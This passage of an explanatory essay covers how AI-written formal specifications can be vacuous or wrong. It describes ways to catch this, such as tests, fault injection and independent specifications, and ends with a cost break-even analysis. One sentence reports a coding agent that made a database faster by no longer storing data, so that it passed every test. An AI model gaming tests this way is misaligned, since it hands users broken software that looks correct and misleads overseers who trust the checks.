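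Some wrong programs still passed, either because the specification was too weak to exclude the error or because it copied the error from the code. In the cabinet example, an AI might copy an error by reading "dose > max + 1" in the program and concluding that the hospital allows one milligram over the maximum. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem. A method that reasoned about the programs in ordinary language was better at predicting which ones met their requirements.

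In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined AI-written programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They reproduced an earlier method with Claude Opus 4.7 and looked at what each accepted program guaranteed. They then ran their own method, which rejects any program whose guarantee does not refer to a separately written specification. The table also includes two results from other researchers that Tolmach and Klaus report.

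| What AI wrote | Result of the formal check | Result of a stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Simple programs, earlier method | 99.1% accepted | 1.9% of these had a guarantee tied to the specification |
| Simple programs, stricter method | all accepted and tied to a specification | 11–15% failed hidden tests |
| Graduate-level mathematics in Lean | 89.5% of statements compiled | 60.5% were faithful |
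| Models of real distributed systems | nearly 100% on syntax | about 46% on agreement with the code |

The 1.9% looks worse than it is. About 95% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, mainly because the method's example prompt did not contain one. Vempaty and colleagues also warn that a guarantee can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. The 1.9% therefore shows how little "99.1% verified" can mean, but not how often AI misunderstands a requirement. The second row is better evidence of that, although a failed test does not prove that the specification was at fault.

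All these studies used models that newer ones have since overtaken, and the error rates have probably fallen. But verifiers will still expose errors in proofs more readily than weak requirements. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) examined errors in the annotations that a verifier needs to complete a proof. Most of these errors made verification fail, and changes to simple annotations would have fixed nearly half. An AI can correct such errors by trying again until the verifier accepts the result, but a weak requirement produces no error message to prompt a correction.

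### Finding the errors

Programmers can find a bad requirement by testing it on cases with known answers, checking that it allows the right answers and excludes the wrong ones. For the premature baby, "0.8 kilograms, 0.8 milligrams released" is a wrong answer that the weak and the wrongly translated requirements both allow. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) applied such tests to AI-written solutions for 110 Dafny programs and caught bad postconditions that the verifier had accepted with the code. Tests can also expose a requirement that is too narrow. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), an AI required a number k to be less than the count of distinct items in a list, and a test with equal values revealed that the two could also be equal.

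Testers can also deliberately add faults to the program. If the hospital changes the program to release a hundred milligrams to every baby and the proof still succeeds, something is wrong with the requirement. This check catches the vacuous requirement, which a list of right and wrong doses might miss if the test also stored weights as whole numbers.

Another method is to have someone who has not seen the code write a second version of the requirement from the English rule. A proof tool can then look for a case that one version allows and the other forbids. This helps against requirements copied from faulty code, but the two versions can share a mistake. The risk is greater when AI writes both, since AI models learn from much the same texts. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for a model of the database Etcd, it returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm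 Etcd uses. The model passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's code. A second AI might well have produced the same textbook version.

The remaining work is human review, which AI can support but not yet replace. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the cryptography company Succinct reports that having Claude verify the mathematics in one of its papers took one to two times as long as writing the paper. Claude took no shortcuts that the company could find, and the work exposed a real bug. But the trusted part contained mistakes, some of which weakened a theorem, and the reviewers found most of the problems only after building a tool to make the material easier to read.

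None of these methods reliably finds a requirement that nobody has written down. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed every test because nobody had thought to test whether it stored data.

### Is the specification now the scarce resource?

Keles argues that when people used to hear that a compiler or a kernel was "formally verified", they could assume that the properties were worth proving. The work took years, researchers staked their reputations on it, and other experts reviewed it and built on it. Even so, the verified systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than those experts could review. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties they have proved. This would be an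 improvement, because a hospital learns much more from "no crash on inputs under 64 MB" than from "verified".

The strongest evidence against a general shortage is that some specifications take little work to write. Anthropic took its properties from existing tests, and lean-zip's main requirement is a single line. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that generates the specification for a translated program from the original. Such sources work when somebody has already settled the right behaviour, as with the ACAS Xu networks, where a table defined it. If the original program is wrong, though, a perfect translation will be wrong in the same way. The cabinet's rules for premature babies have no original to copy, so pharmacists have to work them out. Keles similarly notes that engineers can define precisely what a car's engine should do but have no formula for a good seat.

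### The new break-even point

AI has reduced only part of E, the extra cost of verification in the break-even calculation E < S + r × L. Suppose that $80,000 of the $100,000 for proving the dose check went on writing the proof, and that AI cuts this to $4,000. Stating and reviewing the requirements still costs $20,000, which is now more than four fifths of the $24,000 total. The same $40,000 saved in testing and repairs now more than covers that total, even if the proof never prevents an overdose. Repeating the proof after each change to the program also becomes cheap, as long as the requirements stay the same.

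The saving S may shrink too, because AI also makes testing and repairs cheaper. If S falls to $10,000, the proof has to prevent $14,000 in losses. With overdoses at $2 million each, r must be at least 0.007, down from 0.03.

AI changes r itself in some settings. Where attackers use AI to search for bugs, a proof that rules out a class of bugs prevents more failures than it used to. This is largely why Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ARIA's redirected programme all began with security. For the cabinet, r has hardly changed, because even a proof of the code that took no effort to write cannot correct wrong limits in the drug list.
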